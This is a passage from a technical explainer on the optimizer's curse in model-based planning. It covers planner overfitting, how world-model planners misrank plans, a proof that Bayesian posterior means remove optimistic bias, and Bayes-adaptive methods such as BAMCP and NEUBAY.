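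The planners did much better than that in simulation. Arumugam and colleagues gave them between 5 and 50 short records of random behavior, or about 2.5 to 25 observations of each action in each state. Regret fell and then rose as $\beta$ increased. Planners with a very small $\beta$ gave little weight to future rewards, while those with a $\beta$ close to the true discount factor fitted their policies to errors in the model, which the researchers call "planner overfitting". The best value of $\beta$ rose as the data increased.

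They found nearly a mirror image of this curve when they left the discount factor alone and made the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. A planner that assumes it can't reliably carry out a precise sequence of actions has less opportunity to exploit errors in its model. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and that amount fell as the data increased.

Their explanation covers any restriction on the policies. The regret is at most the value lost by excluding better policies, plus twice the largest error in the estimated value of any remaining policy. As more policies are allowed, the loss from exclusion can only fall and the largest error can only rise. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, prove a similar bound for planners that consider only some of the actions in each state.

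### Low regret alongside a gap

Single-model planning can still work well despite these results. Hardt and Recht write that it is "optimal or near optimal in a surprising number of scenarios". One favorable case is a problem small enough to tabulate every action in every state. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) point out in *POMRL* that the part of the bound that comes from model error vanishes as the number of observations grows. With enough observations, the planner can use the true discount factor and expect little regret.

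When a planner picks the policy with the highest estimated value, there may be a gap between its forecast and the policy's true value. For example, with a thousand equally good policies and independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the forecast will be too high by 0.32 on average. Four times as much data would halve the errors and therefore the gap, but no finite amount would eliminate it.

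Feedback can also keep regret low. Hardt and Recht note that it often compensates for modelling errors in engineering. A controller that observes the actual state after each step can correct its course, even if its initial forecast was wrong.

### What happens when planners search more

*Search or Scoring?* tested whether more search helps planners that use learned visual models. The researchers gave simulated robots a picture of a goal. For each sequence of actions, the model predicts the features of the final image, and the planner measures their distance from the features of the goal image. A smaller distance means a higher value, so the planner overrates a plan if the real distance turns out larger than predicted. The standard planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the ten with the smallest predicted distances, samples again around those, and repeats this up to 30 times.

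A planner of this kind can fail because it never tried a good sequence or because it misjudged the ones it tried. To tell these apart, the researchers computed the predicted cost of a solution they knew would work. If the solution had a lower predicted cost than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault. If not, prediction errors had made at least one failing sequence look as good as the solution. On two simple tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and going through a door in a wall, most failures came from the search. On two sets of robot-arm tasks, Metaworld and RoboCasa, most came from the predictions. The clearest case was the DINO-WM model on Metaworld, where in all 67 failures the planner had tried at least one sequence with a predicted cost no higher than the known solution's.

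The problem lay in the predicted images, not in the measure of cost. The researchers executed the plans on Metaworld and computed the same cost from the images that the robot actually reached. They then measured the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. This was 0.94 for the real images and 0.54 for the predicted ones. When they compared successes and failures on the same task, the real cost put 98% of the pairs in the right order. The predicted cost did so for only 25%, so it was usually lower for the failure than for the success.

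The error depended on how the plan was selected. With DINO-WM on Metaworld, the model overestimated the cost of the known solution, which the planner had not selected, by a median of 0.58. For the lowest-cost demonstration out of 100 recorded ones, the overestimate was only 0.14. For the lowest-cost sequence in the planner's final sample, the model underestimated the cost by 0.29. The planner's sequences also lie further from the training data than the demonstrations do, so the wider choice is not the only reason for the difference.

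The researchers then made the search four times as large for both DINO-WM and a second model, JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks with either model, but it lowered the real cost on only 48 tasks with one model and 53 with the other. The number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a difference that chance could explain. On the block-pushing task, where the predictions are more accurate, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96, and reductions in predicted cost tended to go with reductions in real cost. The contrast between the two environments was clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM.

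A larger search also samples different sequences, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sequences. To isolate that effect, the researchers collected 30 demonstrations for each of 168 new Metaworld tasks and executed all of them. They then used the model to choose from random subsets. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with DINO-WM.

| Demonstrations available | Lowest predicted cost | Lowest real cost | At least one would succeed |
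|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 54 | 68 | 77 |
| 30 | 50 | 80 | 95 |

With 30 demonstrations, at least one would almost always have worked, but on average the model's choice did little better than a random pick. Going from one demonstration to 30 raised the success rate from 47% to 63% in the third of tasks where the model ranked the demonstrations most accurately, but lowered it from 42% to 32% in the third where it ranked them least accurately.

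In this test, the cost predictions became more accurate as the search grew. With one demonstration, the predicted cost averaged 0.80 and the real cost 0.65, so the model was too pessimistic. With 30 to choose from, the chosen demonstration had a predicted cost of 0.53 and a real cost of 0.51, because the tendency to select demonstrations with underestimated costs nearly cancelled the pessimism. Regret rose from 0.07 with two demonstrations to 0.30 with 30, so someone who checked only the gap would have wrongly concluded that the planner was improving.

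The square root law assumes that the list of plans doesn't depend on the errors. A planner that samples repeatedly around its best-scoring sequences violates this assumption. If those sequences score well because of errors, the next round will contain more like them, possibly further from the training data, where the errors are larger. The gap can then grow faster than it would under the law.

To rule out differences between the tasks as the explanation, the researchers also reduced the model's numerical precision while keeping the block-pushing task the same. With DINO-WM, prediction errors accounted for 22% of failures at full precision, 80% at six bits, and 100% at three bits. JEPA-WM was less affected by the loss of precision, but it also reached 100% at three bits.

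Where the predictions are poor, a planner may do better without them. On the 168 new Metaworld tasks, the robot solved 127 by carrying out the average of the actions in the 30 demonstrations. Letting DINO-WM choose one of the same demonstrations solved 84, and letting JEPA-WM choose solved 87. (This is an average of recorded actions, which is different from the whole-class planner's average over models.)

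The comparison slightly favors averaging, because the researchers selected the demonstrations partly by where the robot's hand should end up. Without that information, averaging solved only 13 tasks. Hand position doesn't explain the whole advantage, though. When only the object had to reach its goal, averaging succeeded on 138 tasks and the models' choices on 108 and 107. Averaging also fails when different demonstrations can't sensibly be combined. On the wall task, where demonstrations pass through the door at different times, averaging solved 3 of 64 tasks, while a search that started from demonstrations solved 59.

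### A large gap that search did not explain

Younger measured the gap directly for planners that steer a simulated robot around hazards, and found little sign that a stronger search widened it. Two of the planners only sampled sequences of actions. A third began with a much smaller sample and then improved a plan using the model's gradients, which show how small changes in each action would alter the prediction. One might expect this third planner to find more of the model's errors.

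Every planner was too optimistic by about 2, a large error compared with the gradient-based planner's average return of 1.30 per episode on the easier task in the main comparison. The average gap ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 when the planners looked 10 steps ahead, and from 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. The longer horizon may not have caused the increase, because each horizon had its own trained model. The gradient-based planner's gap was within the range of the samplers' gaps at 10 and 20 steps. At 30 steps it was 0.02 above that range, but this difference is too small to distinguish from chance. A version of this planner that skipped the initial sampling was the most optimistic at 20 and 30 steps.

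Younger attributes the shared optimism to the deliberately high estimate of value beyond the planned steps. The study also used this estimate to guard against exploitation of the model, because training the estimate never requires a value for an action outside the recorded data.

The similar gaps are also compatible with the growth law. In the main comparison, the samplers drew 128 times as many sequences as the gradient-based planner did before its refinement. Even if the errors were independent and normal, the extra plans would raise the largest error by only about a third. Sequences evaluated by the same network will share many errors, which makes the increase smaller, so any additional exploitation may have been too small to detect.

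## Why averaging over all the models closes the gap

The planners that overrated their choices all treated one set of estimates as correct. The whole-class planner also compares every plan and reports the highest number it finds, but its gap averages exactly zero if its prior is right and it knows how each model generates data. This holds however many plans and models there are.

### The proof

Let $D$ be all the data the planner has. The whole-class planner's predicted value for plan $a$ is the plan's posterior mean, which is its average value under the posterior:

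$$\hat v(a) = E[v(a)\mid D] = \sum_{m \in M} p(m\mid D)\,V(a,m).$$

Imagine a long series of decisions. In each one, chance settles which model is true, with the probabilities in the prior, and the true model generates the data. The planner sees the data and picks a plan $\hat a$ by any rule that uses only the data. Then

$$E[\hat v(\hat a) - v(\hat a)] = 0.$$

In all the decisions where the planner saw one particular data set, the rule picked the same plan, say plan 7. The true value of plan 7 varies across these decisions because different models can produce the same data. By definition, its average is the posterior mean of plan 7, which is the value the planner predicted. The gap therefore averages zero for this data set. The same argument applies to every other data set, so the gap averages zero overall.

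Plan 7 may have ranked first because of luck in the data, but its posterior mean already accounts for that. The proof doesn't depend on the number of plans or models, and it doesn't require the planner to pick the highest value. A planner that always chose the plan with the lowest posterior mean would also predict its value correctly on average.

The rule must not use information about the truth that is missing from $D$. Suppose a seller who knows the true values withdraws the best plans before the planner chooses. The remaining plans look the same as before but are worth less on average, so the planner will overrate them unless it treats the withdrawal as data.

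The gap averages zero for each data set, so it also averages zero over any group of data sets. The forecasts are therefore also calibrated. For example, across all the cases in which the planner predicted 5, the chosen plans average 5.

This doesn't contradict the basic inequality, which assumed that the estimate for the best plan is right on average when the true values are fixed. Smith and Winkler explain that raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, while posterior means are unbiased given the estimates. A planner has the estimates but not the true values when it chooses, so it needs values that are unbiased given the estimates.

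The proof applies the "tower property", the rule that averaging conditional averages gives the overall average. A reader of Gelman's post was puzzled that the curse seemed to violate this rule, then worked out that the curse arises when the planner treats estimates of the conditional averages as the real ones.

### Ten plans with noisy estimates

Suppose the true values of the plans come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each raw estimate adds an independent normal error with variance 4. The posterior mean of a plan with raw estimate $x$ is

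$$\frac{1}{1+4}\,x = 0.2x.$$

The raw estimates have a variance of 5, and the true values account for only 1 of that. So on average, a fifth of a raw estimate is true value and the rest is error.

With ten plans, the highest raw estimate averages 3.44. The posterior mean for that plan averages 0.69, which matches what the plan delivers on average. A planner that trusted the raw estimates would choose the same plan and also get 0.69 on average, 2.75 less than it predicted.

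| Number of plans | Highest raw estimate | Its posterior mean | True value of the chosen plan | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 plans to 1,000 raises the face-value planner's gap from 2.75 to 5.80. The whole-class planner's forecast also rises, from 0.69 to 1.45, but only because its chosen plan really is better.

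Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, simulated this case with ten drugs in place of ten plans. He picked one of the ten at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest observed activity in another 500. He then fitted a line to each group to predict true activity from observed activity. The slope was 0.19 for the drugs picked at random and 0.20 for the winners, and in theory it is 0.2 for both. The same discount is therefore right for both groups, and a drug with an observed activity of 3 has a true activity of about 0.6 on average, whether it was the best of ten or a random pick.

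The same reasoning applies to the whole posterior, not only its mean. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 gene measurements and kept the 932 most extreme. For each, he computed the posterior with the right prior and used it to find a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The ranges contained the true value in 888 cases, or 95.3%.

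### Why the number of rivals doesn't matter

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid stated the general principle that a posterior is the same whether someone chose the quantity of interest before or after looking at the results, because the posterior is "already fully conditioned on the data" (quoted by Senn).

The multiplier is 0.2 whether a drug is the best of ten or the best of a thousand. A drug with a raw estimate of 3.44 has a posterior mean of 0.69 regardless of how many others it was compared with. This looks wrong to anyone trained in classical statistics, which requires a larger correction when the winner is selected from more candidates. The best of a thousand does get a larger correction on average, but only because its raw estimate tends to be higher.

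The correction is small when the prior is wide. If the true values have a variance of 400 instead of 1, the multiplier is 0.99. The highest of ten raw estimates then averages 30.9, and the posterior mean is only 0.3 lower. If the ten plans were equally good, the same errors would inflate the highest estimate by 3.1 on average. When true values typically differ by 20 or more and errors are typically about 2, the plan with the highest estimate usually ranks first because its true value is high.

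Senn explains the paradox by how much knowledge a prior contains. Someone who knows the mean, the variance and the normal shape of the distribution of true values knows as much as someone who has already seen a vast number of true values. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013), he drew samples of up to 10,000 from a normal prior, and even 1,000 draws reproduced the curve only fairly well. The results for nine other drugs add nothing to that knowledge. Dawid accepted the logic but thought the standard priors claim an unreasonable amount of knowledge, which is a problem if they are wrong.

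### Data that the planner never saw

The proof requires a posterior based on all the data, including whatever determined which results reached the planner. Senn gives an example in which this requirement isn't met. Someone measures one drug 200 times, splits the measurements at random into ten batches of 20, and reports only the batch with the highest mean. A Bayesian does have to correct for this selection, because the nine unreported batches measured the same drug and all had lower means. No correction was needed when the ten results came from ten different drugs, because the other nine contained no information about the winner.

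Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, draw the same distinction for online experiments at Meta, which launches product changes that do well in randomised tests. The ordinary posterior for each launched change is right if Meta tests many different changes and launches those that pass a threshold, but it needs an adjustment if Meta tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that passed.

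Let $\theta$ be the true effect of a change, $y$ the test result and $S$ the event that the result passes. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the prior and $f(y\mid\theta)$ the probability density of the result given the effect. Among the results that pass, the joint density of effect and result is

$$\frac{\pi(\theta)\,f(y\mid\theta)}{\Pr(S)} \;\text{ for many changes}, \qquad \frac{\pi(\theta)\,f(y\mid\theta)}{\Pr(S\mid\theta)} \;\text{ for one change tested repeatedly}.$$

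$\Pr(S)$ is the same for every $\theta$, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the density into a posterior. $\Pr(S\mid\theta)$ is smaller for worse changes, so dividing by it shifts the posterior toward them.

The adjustment can be large, as an example from Yekutieli shows. Students' true abilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, test scores add an error with variance 1, and a college admits students who score above 0. A professor who sees that an admitted student scored 1 should estimate the student's ability at 0.5, the same as if there were no admission rule. But if each student resits the test until they score above 0, and the professor sees only the last score, which is again 1, the right estimate is only about 0.1. Almost anyone will pass eventually, so passing is weak evidence of ability.

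A planner is in the same position as the teacher if an analyst reruns a noisy simulation of one plan until the result looks good and passes on only the last run. The planner can still average over its models, but its account of how the data arose has to include the reruns.

### Smith and Winkler's remedy

Smith and Winkler used this reasoning to propose a correction they called "disciplined skepticism". The planner gives the true values of the plans a prior distribution and specifies how accurate its estimates are for any given true values. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior and ranks the plans by posterior mean instead of raw estimate.

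Choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean does not bring the curse back, because the posterior mean already allows for every error that the planner can anticipate from its data, including the error that made a plan look best. A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about this method, objected that the adjustment only produces a new batch of estimates, so picking the highest one leads to the same problem again. The objection would be right if the planner could still expect to find errors in the winner's new estimate.

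If the prior and the accuracy are the same for every plan, as in the ten-plan example, the adjustment lowers the forecast without changing the choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are less accurate than others, as with the raffle prizes. Another reader of the post gave a similar example with ten boxes of gold coins. The number printed on each box is the number of coins inside plus the difference between two dice rolls. One box uses one-sided dice, so its printed 50 is exact. The other nine use 20-sided dice, and the highest number printed on them is 60.

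Suppose the planner knows that boxes of the second kind hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The posterior mean for the box marked 60 is then about 49, so the planner takes the box marked 50. In the reader's example, the box marked 60 held 45 coins.

Gelman, Rogard and Lu used a similar method in their 2007 paper. Their hierarchical Bayesian model treats the values of the options as draws from a common distribution and also estimates that distribution from the data. They also considered the parametric bootstrap, which estimates the bias by simulating new data from a fitted model.

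In 2026, Gelman judged Smith and Winkler's paper better than his own because it made a stronger case that the problem matters. He sees the two papers as covering different cases of one principle. One covers a single choice among many options, and the other covers many choices between two options. Posterior means close the gap in both cases. If the forecast for each situation is right on average, so is the forecast for the whole policy.

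### From uncertain values to uncertain models

The proof doesn't require the candidate models to resemble each other. They may even disagree about what causes what, as in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*. In its main example, a government agency finds that people who attend a training program are more likely to have jobs. Either the training helps people find work, or people with good job prospects are more likely to sign up. Expanding the program would raise employment in the first case but not in the second.

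Suppose the first explanation has a probability of 60% given the data. Expanding the program costs 7 and brings benefits of 10 if training works and none if it doesn't. A planner that adopts the likelier explanation predicts a net value of 3 and expands the program. The whole-class planner calculates $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-7) = -1$ and leaves the program as it is.

The paper proves that averaging of this kind gives the best decision, on these assumptions:

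- A best action exists. The paper guarantees this by requiring a closed and bounded set of actions and a finite loss that varies continuously with the action.
- One of the two causal explanations is true, and the true explanation, its parameters and the data arise in the way that the planner's model describes.
- The planner's prior probabilities for the explanations and their parameters match the frequencies with which they are true.

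The planner then minimises its average loss given the data. The proof takes one step, because under these assumptions the weighted average the planner minimises is the true average loss. A second theorem extends the result from one data set to the average over all of them. The paper calls this result "frequentist", a term that usually refers to performance for a fixed truth. But the result still averages over the possible truths, weighted by the prior, so it doesn't guarantee good performance under each one.

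Both theorems are only about the decision. The forecast is also right on average, which follows from the earlier proof if we take the two explanations and their parameters as the candidate models.

The paper also gives an example of averaging failing, but the failure would occur only if the planner averaged the two recommended actions. By the paper's own definition, the planner averages the losses. In the example, the two explanations are equally likely and imply opposite effects, and any action whose effect is too small incurs a large fixed loss. The paper argues that averaging may then lead to an action near zero, which incurs this loss under both explanations. Such an action has the highest possible average loss, so a planner that averages losses would not choose it.

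Averaging is also necessary within a single type of model if its parameters are uncertain. Simeone shows that a planner that maximizes only average value needs the posterior over the parameters, and that a point estimate discards this uncertainty. In the example of the customer who keeps paying, suppose the probability of staying is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. A single-model planner that uses the average probability, 0.9, predicts a total of 10. This is too pessimistic, and averaging over both models corrects it, since the whole-class planner predicts the true average of 13.33.

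*Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (Xu, Craiu and Sun, 2011) combines both kinds of averaging. Genetic studies tend to report only effects that pass a significance test, and estimates of those effects tend to be too high. Xu, Craiu and Sun use a prior that allows for the possibility that a significant result is pure chance, and they average the estimates from several models that assume different degrees of confidence in the test. In studies with little power to detect real effects, their estimates did better than a standard correction based only on the probability of the data given a significant result.

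### Right on average, wrong for each truth

The gap averages zero over all the possible truths, weighted by the prior, but it can be far from zero for any one truth. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, describe a gambler, Alice, who assigns a probability of 0.1 to a die being loaded. A loaded die shows a five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. Her probability rises to 0.118 if the first throw shows a five and falls to 0.096 otherwise.

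Alice now has a ticket that pays 1 if the die is loaded and nothing if it is fair, and she values it after one throw.

- If the die is loaded, the ticket is worth 1. She values it at 0.101 on average, which is 0.899 too low.
- If the die is fair, the ticket is worth 0. She values it at 0.100 on average, which is 0.100 too high.

The die is nine times as likely to be fair as loaded, so the small overestimates when it is fair exactly offset the large underestimate when it is loaded. The average gap is zero only when taken over both cases.

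Francetich and Kreps prove that, whatever the truth is, the probability a Bayesian assigns to it rises on average as data arrive, unless the data are uninformative. The rise may be tiny, and it isn't guaranteed in any particular case. If Alice's die is loaded, the first throw raises her probability that it is loaded from 0.1 to 0.1006 on average, but there is an 80% chance that the throw lowers it.

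The same thing happens when a planner selects among plans. If all ten plans in the normal example are worth 0, the whole-class planner still predicts 0.62 on average for its choice and gets 0. If they are all worth 1, it predicts 0.82 on average and gets 1. The planner is therefore too optimistic when all the plans are worthless, but it gave that situation very little probability and had no way to know that it had arisen.

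### The regret that remains

In the ten-plan example, the truly best plan is worth 1.54 on average, and the plan the planner chooses is worth 0.69. The planner does 0.85 worse than someone who knows the true values, but no one with the same data could do better on average.

No other use of the data would bring average regret below 0.85, because maximising average value also minimises average regret. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) derives the same equivalence for economic policies with quadratic losses, which grow with the square of the distance from a target.

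Berman and colleagues point out that a firm usually wants to find the best option and also needs to estimate its effect accurately, to justify adopting it and set expectations. With the right prior, ranking by posterior mean does both. However, it does not accurately estimate the value of the truly best plan. The planner's forecast of 0.69 is right for the plan it chose but 0.85 below the average value of the truly best plan. This inflation of −0.85 exactly offsets the regret of 0.85, so the gap is zero.

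Better data reduce the planner's regret relative to the truly best plan. With four times as many measurements of each plan, the error variance falls from 4 to 1 and the multiplier rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The chosen plan's predicted and actual values then both average 1.09, and the regret falls to 0.45.

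## Carrying model uncertainty through a multi-step plan

A planner can assign the right probabilities to its models and still overrate its plans. The previous section's result applies only to the chosen plan's average value over all the models. For a plan with many steps, this average takes a lot of computation, and two tempting shortcuts produce a different value.

### Averaging each model's best value

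One shortcut is to find the best plan under each model and average the values of those plans. In the toy case, every model has a specialist worth 10, so this average is 10. But no single plan averages more than 5 across the models. The planner would get 10 only if it learned the true model before choosing.

The shortcut swaps the order of two operations, and the result can't be too low:

$$\max_{a}\sum_{m} p(m)\,V(a,m) \;\le\; \sum_{m} p(m)\,\max_{a} V(a,m).$$

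Under each model, the best plan for that model is worth at least as much as any plan fixed in advance. Averaged over the models, choosing the best plan for each is therefore worth at least as much as the best fixed plan. Decision theorists call the difference between these two averages the *expected value of perfect information*. It is the most a planner should pay to learn the true model before choosing, and in the toy case it is 5. Health economists use it to put a price on the uncertainty about a new treatment.

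If a planner uses the right-hand side as its forecast, the gap between forecast and result grows with the number of plans, even if its probabilities are perfect. In the earlier example with ten plans and noisy estimates, it would forecast 1.54, the average value of the truly best plan, and get 0.69, a gap of 0.85. With 1,000 plans, it would forecast 3.24 and get 1.45, a gap of 1.79.

Hindsight optimisation, a planning method, makes this swap deliberately. It samples several possible futures, finds the best plan for each as if that future were known, and averages the results. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) describes the method for a driver looking for a parking space. In each sampled future, the solver picks the best space that will be free when the driver arrives. A real driver may find that space taken, so the estimated cost is a lower limit on the cost of any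 real strategy. *DESPOT* (2016), a planner for problems with hidden information, uses the same calculation to set a valid upper limit on a plan's value.

The shortcut can also lead to bad decisions. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) studies a planner that scores each first action by its immediate reward plus the average of the best later reward it could get if it knew the future. Suppose the planner in the toy case can postpone its choice, but doing so loses 1 unit of reward and teaches it nothing. Taking the safe plan now is worth 5. Postponing seems worth 9, because the planner assumes that it will know the true model next time. It postpones, faces the same comparison again, and keeps losing 1. The paper's term for the quantity that limits such losses is "hindsight bias".

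### Replacing the models with their average

The other shortcut is to merge all the models into one average model and plan with that. Suppose a method succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.1, both equally likely, and the planner will try it twice. In the average model each try succeeds with probability 0.5, so the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. The correct figure is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-0.1^2) + \tfrac12\,(1-0.9^2) = \tfrac12(0.99) + \tfrac12(0.19) = 0.59.$$

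Both tries use the same method, so if the first fails, the method is probably the bad one and the second try is more likely to fail too. In the average model, the second try has the same chance of success whether or not the first fails. The resulting error is largest at four or five tries, then shrinks as even the bad method becomes likely to succeed at least once.

| Number of tries | At least one success, average model | At least one success, correct |
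|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.83 |

If a success is worth 10 and a safe alternative is worth 7, the two tries have an expected value of 7.5 under the average model, so the planner chooses them. It gets 5.9 on average, which is a gap of 1.6 from the predicted value and a regret of 1.1 relative to the safe alternative.

Drawing a new model before each step has the same effect. Each try then succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever happened before, so the planner again calculates 0.75. Algorithms in the style of MBPO, a 2019 method, pick a model at random for every imagined step, as Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*.

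For other plans, the average model is too pessimistic. If both tries must succeed, the average model gives a probability of 0.25, but the correct probability is $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41$. The earlier example of the customer who keeps paying is similar. The average model overrates plans that rely on backups and underrates plans that need a run of successes. These errors don't cancel, because the plan with the highest forecast tends to be overrated.

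### Keeping the unknown model fixed

The correct calculation imagines many courses of events, each governed by one model from the first step to the last. The planner doesn't know which model governs the real course of events, but it can learn from what happens along the way. Its plans should therefore include policies that choose each action based on the whole history so far. If $\pi$ stands for such a policy and $D$ for the data, the objective is

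$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{m \in M} p(m\mid D)\,V(\pi, m).$$

This is the whole-class planner's rule, with reactive policies as the plans. The earlier proof applies to any kind of plan, so the gap still averages zero if the prior is right.

Suppose the planner in the toy case chooses ten times while the same model stays true. It could take the safe plan every time and earn 50, or try the specialists in turn until one works and then stay with it. The second approach earns 100 if the first specialist is the right one, 90 if it is the second, 80 if it is the third and 70 if it is the fourth, for an average of 85. With one or two rounds, the safe plan is better because the planner has too little time to use what it learns. With four or more, experimenting earns more on average.

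The average of the models' best values, 100 in this example, is still an upper limit. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) uses this limit to bound how much a planner can gain from information it has not yet collected. Learning could add at most 50 to the safe plan's earnings here, and it adds 35.

Researchers call this approach *Bayes-adaptive planning*. They also describe the problem as an *epistemic partially observable Markov decision process*, or epistemic POMDP. In this description, the full state consists of an ordinary state, which changes and which the planner observes, and the true model, which stays fixed and hidden.

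Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, set out the standard way to turn this into an ordinary planning problem. The planner treats the history $h$ as part of the state. If $P_m$ is the transition probability under model $m$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is

$$P(s'\mid h, a) = \sum_{m} p(m\mid h)\,P_m(s'\mid s,a).$$

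This is also an average over models, but the weights change with the imagined history. In the example with two tries, an imagined failure lowers the probability that the method is good from 0.5 to 0.1. The second try then succeeds with probability $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and the chance of at least one success is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.59$. Averaging at each step is therefore valid if the planner updates the probabilities after every imagined event.

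Updating at every imagined step is slow. BAMCP, the algorithm that Guez and colleagues propose, avoids this by drawing one model at the start of each simulation and keeping it to the end. The simulated policy cannot depend on which model was drawn. In 1,000 simulations of the two tries, about 500 use the good method and 500 the bad one. The first try fails in about 50 of the simulations with the good method and 450 of those with the bad one. After these 500 failures, the second try succeeds about 45 times with each method, or 18% of the time overall. The simulations that reach a given history therefore contain the models in the proportions Bayes' rule would give, although BAMCP never applies the rule during a simulation.

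*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same argument to plan from a fixed dataset. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), $K$ simulations of $T$ steps need about $K$ posterior draws and one update this way, instead of $TK$ draws and many updates.

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with several other algorithms on tasks where the planner learns as it acts. One of those algorithms, BEB, plans with the average model and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. On a small task called Double-loop, BAMCP collected a reward of 388 and BEB 386. In a maze, BAMCP collected 965 and BEB 185. The study compared the rewards the algorithms collected, not the rewards they predicted, and BEB's bonus may account for some of the difference.

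### Why planners approximate

Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is rarely feasible because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten states and two actions, each step multiplies that number by 20, which gives about ten trillion histories after ten steps. A full policy needs an action for each one. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that such policies can be difficult even to store and use.

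The problem is still hard when the policies are limited. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik (2024) look for the policy with the highest expected return over a set of weighted models. This is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems get larger. Their method improves a policy step by step until it reaches a local maximum, which may be worse than the best policy.

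Choosing a suboptimal policy gives the planner less value, but it doesn't create a gap between the forecast and the average result as long as the forecast is the chosen policy's exact average value over the models.

Errors in that average do create a gap, because a planner that estimates it from a few simulations picks the plan with the highest noisy estimate. Suppose 100 plans have the same posterior mean, and the value of each varies independently across the models with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner averages over 25 sampled models, each estimate has an error of about 0.2, and the planner overrates its choice by about 0.5. With 2,500 sampled models, it overrates its choice by about 0.05. The planner can reduce this part of the gap by sampling more models, but it needs more data to reduce the part caused by errors in the data.

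### A bandit with an unseen arm

Ni and colleagues tried to follow the Bayes-adaptive objective closely with neural networks. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, is for *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a planner learns a policy from a fixed set of records and can't collect more before using the policy. Most offline methods are deliberately pessimistic about actions that are rare or missing in the records, but NEUBAY doesn't penalize these actions.

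They first illustrate the idea with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines that pay 1 or nothing. Arm 0 pays half the time. The records contain 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. They trained an *ensemble*, a collection of small neural networks, to predict the payoffs. The networks agreed closely about arm 0 but disagreed roughly ten times as much about arm 1.

The policy then had 100 pulls on a new bandit. A planner with a large enough penalty for disagreement always pulled arm 0. The planner without a penalty tried arm 1 first and then settled on whichever arm seemed better. It earned clearly more than the penalised planner when arm 1 was better, and slightly less when arm 1 was worse, because it had used some pulls to test that arm.

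Pulling arm 0 every time earns 50 on average. If arm 1's payoff probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a planner that knew the better arm in advance would earn 62.5 on average, and one that pulls arm 1 nine times and then keeps the arm with the higher posterior mean would earn about 60.3. A planner that averages each model's best value would forecast 62.5, and one that ignores its chance to learn would forecast 50.

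### Why short simulations brought overestimation back

For more complex tasks, NEUBAY trains its policy on simulated episodes, using one network drawn from the ensemble for the whole of each simulation. The policy has a memory, so it can react to what it has seen. When a simulation stops before the task is over, a learned *value estimate* supplies the expected reward from that point on.

The overestimation returns in the value estimate, a neural network trained partly on its own predictions. The policy favors actions that this network rates highly, including actions that aren't in the records, and its ratings of those may be far too high. This is the optimizer's curse, with the value estimate in place of the single trusted model.

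Longer simulations reduce the effect. If a simulation lasts $H$ steps and $\alpha$ is the discount factor, the error in the value of the first action is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\alpha^{j}\delta_j \;+\; \alpha^{H}\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error in the value estimate at the point where the simulation stops and the $\delta_j$ are the errors from each update along the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, 95% of $\epsilon$ remains after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. The formula measures error relative to the imagined world, so any errors in the model are additional.

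Those errors tend to accumulate in long simulations, so NEUBAY stops a simulation once the networks disagree too much. It measures disagreement as the standard deviation of their predictions and compares this with the disagreement on the recorded data. At a threshold of 1.0, it stops when the disagreement exceeds the highest value for any recorded step. At 0.9, it stops when the disagreement exceeds that of 90% of the recorded steps, so even a simulation that looked just like the data would soon end. Stopping carries no penalty, because the value estimate accounts for the remaining steps.

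The table shows the average scores at different thresholds, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one. For Adroit and AntMaze, the averages leave out tasks where the scores were zero.

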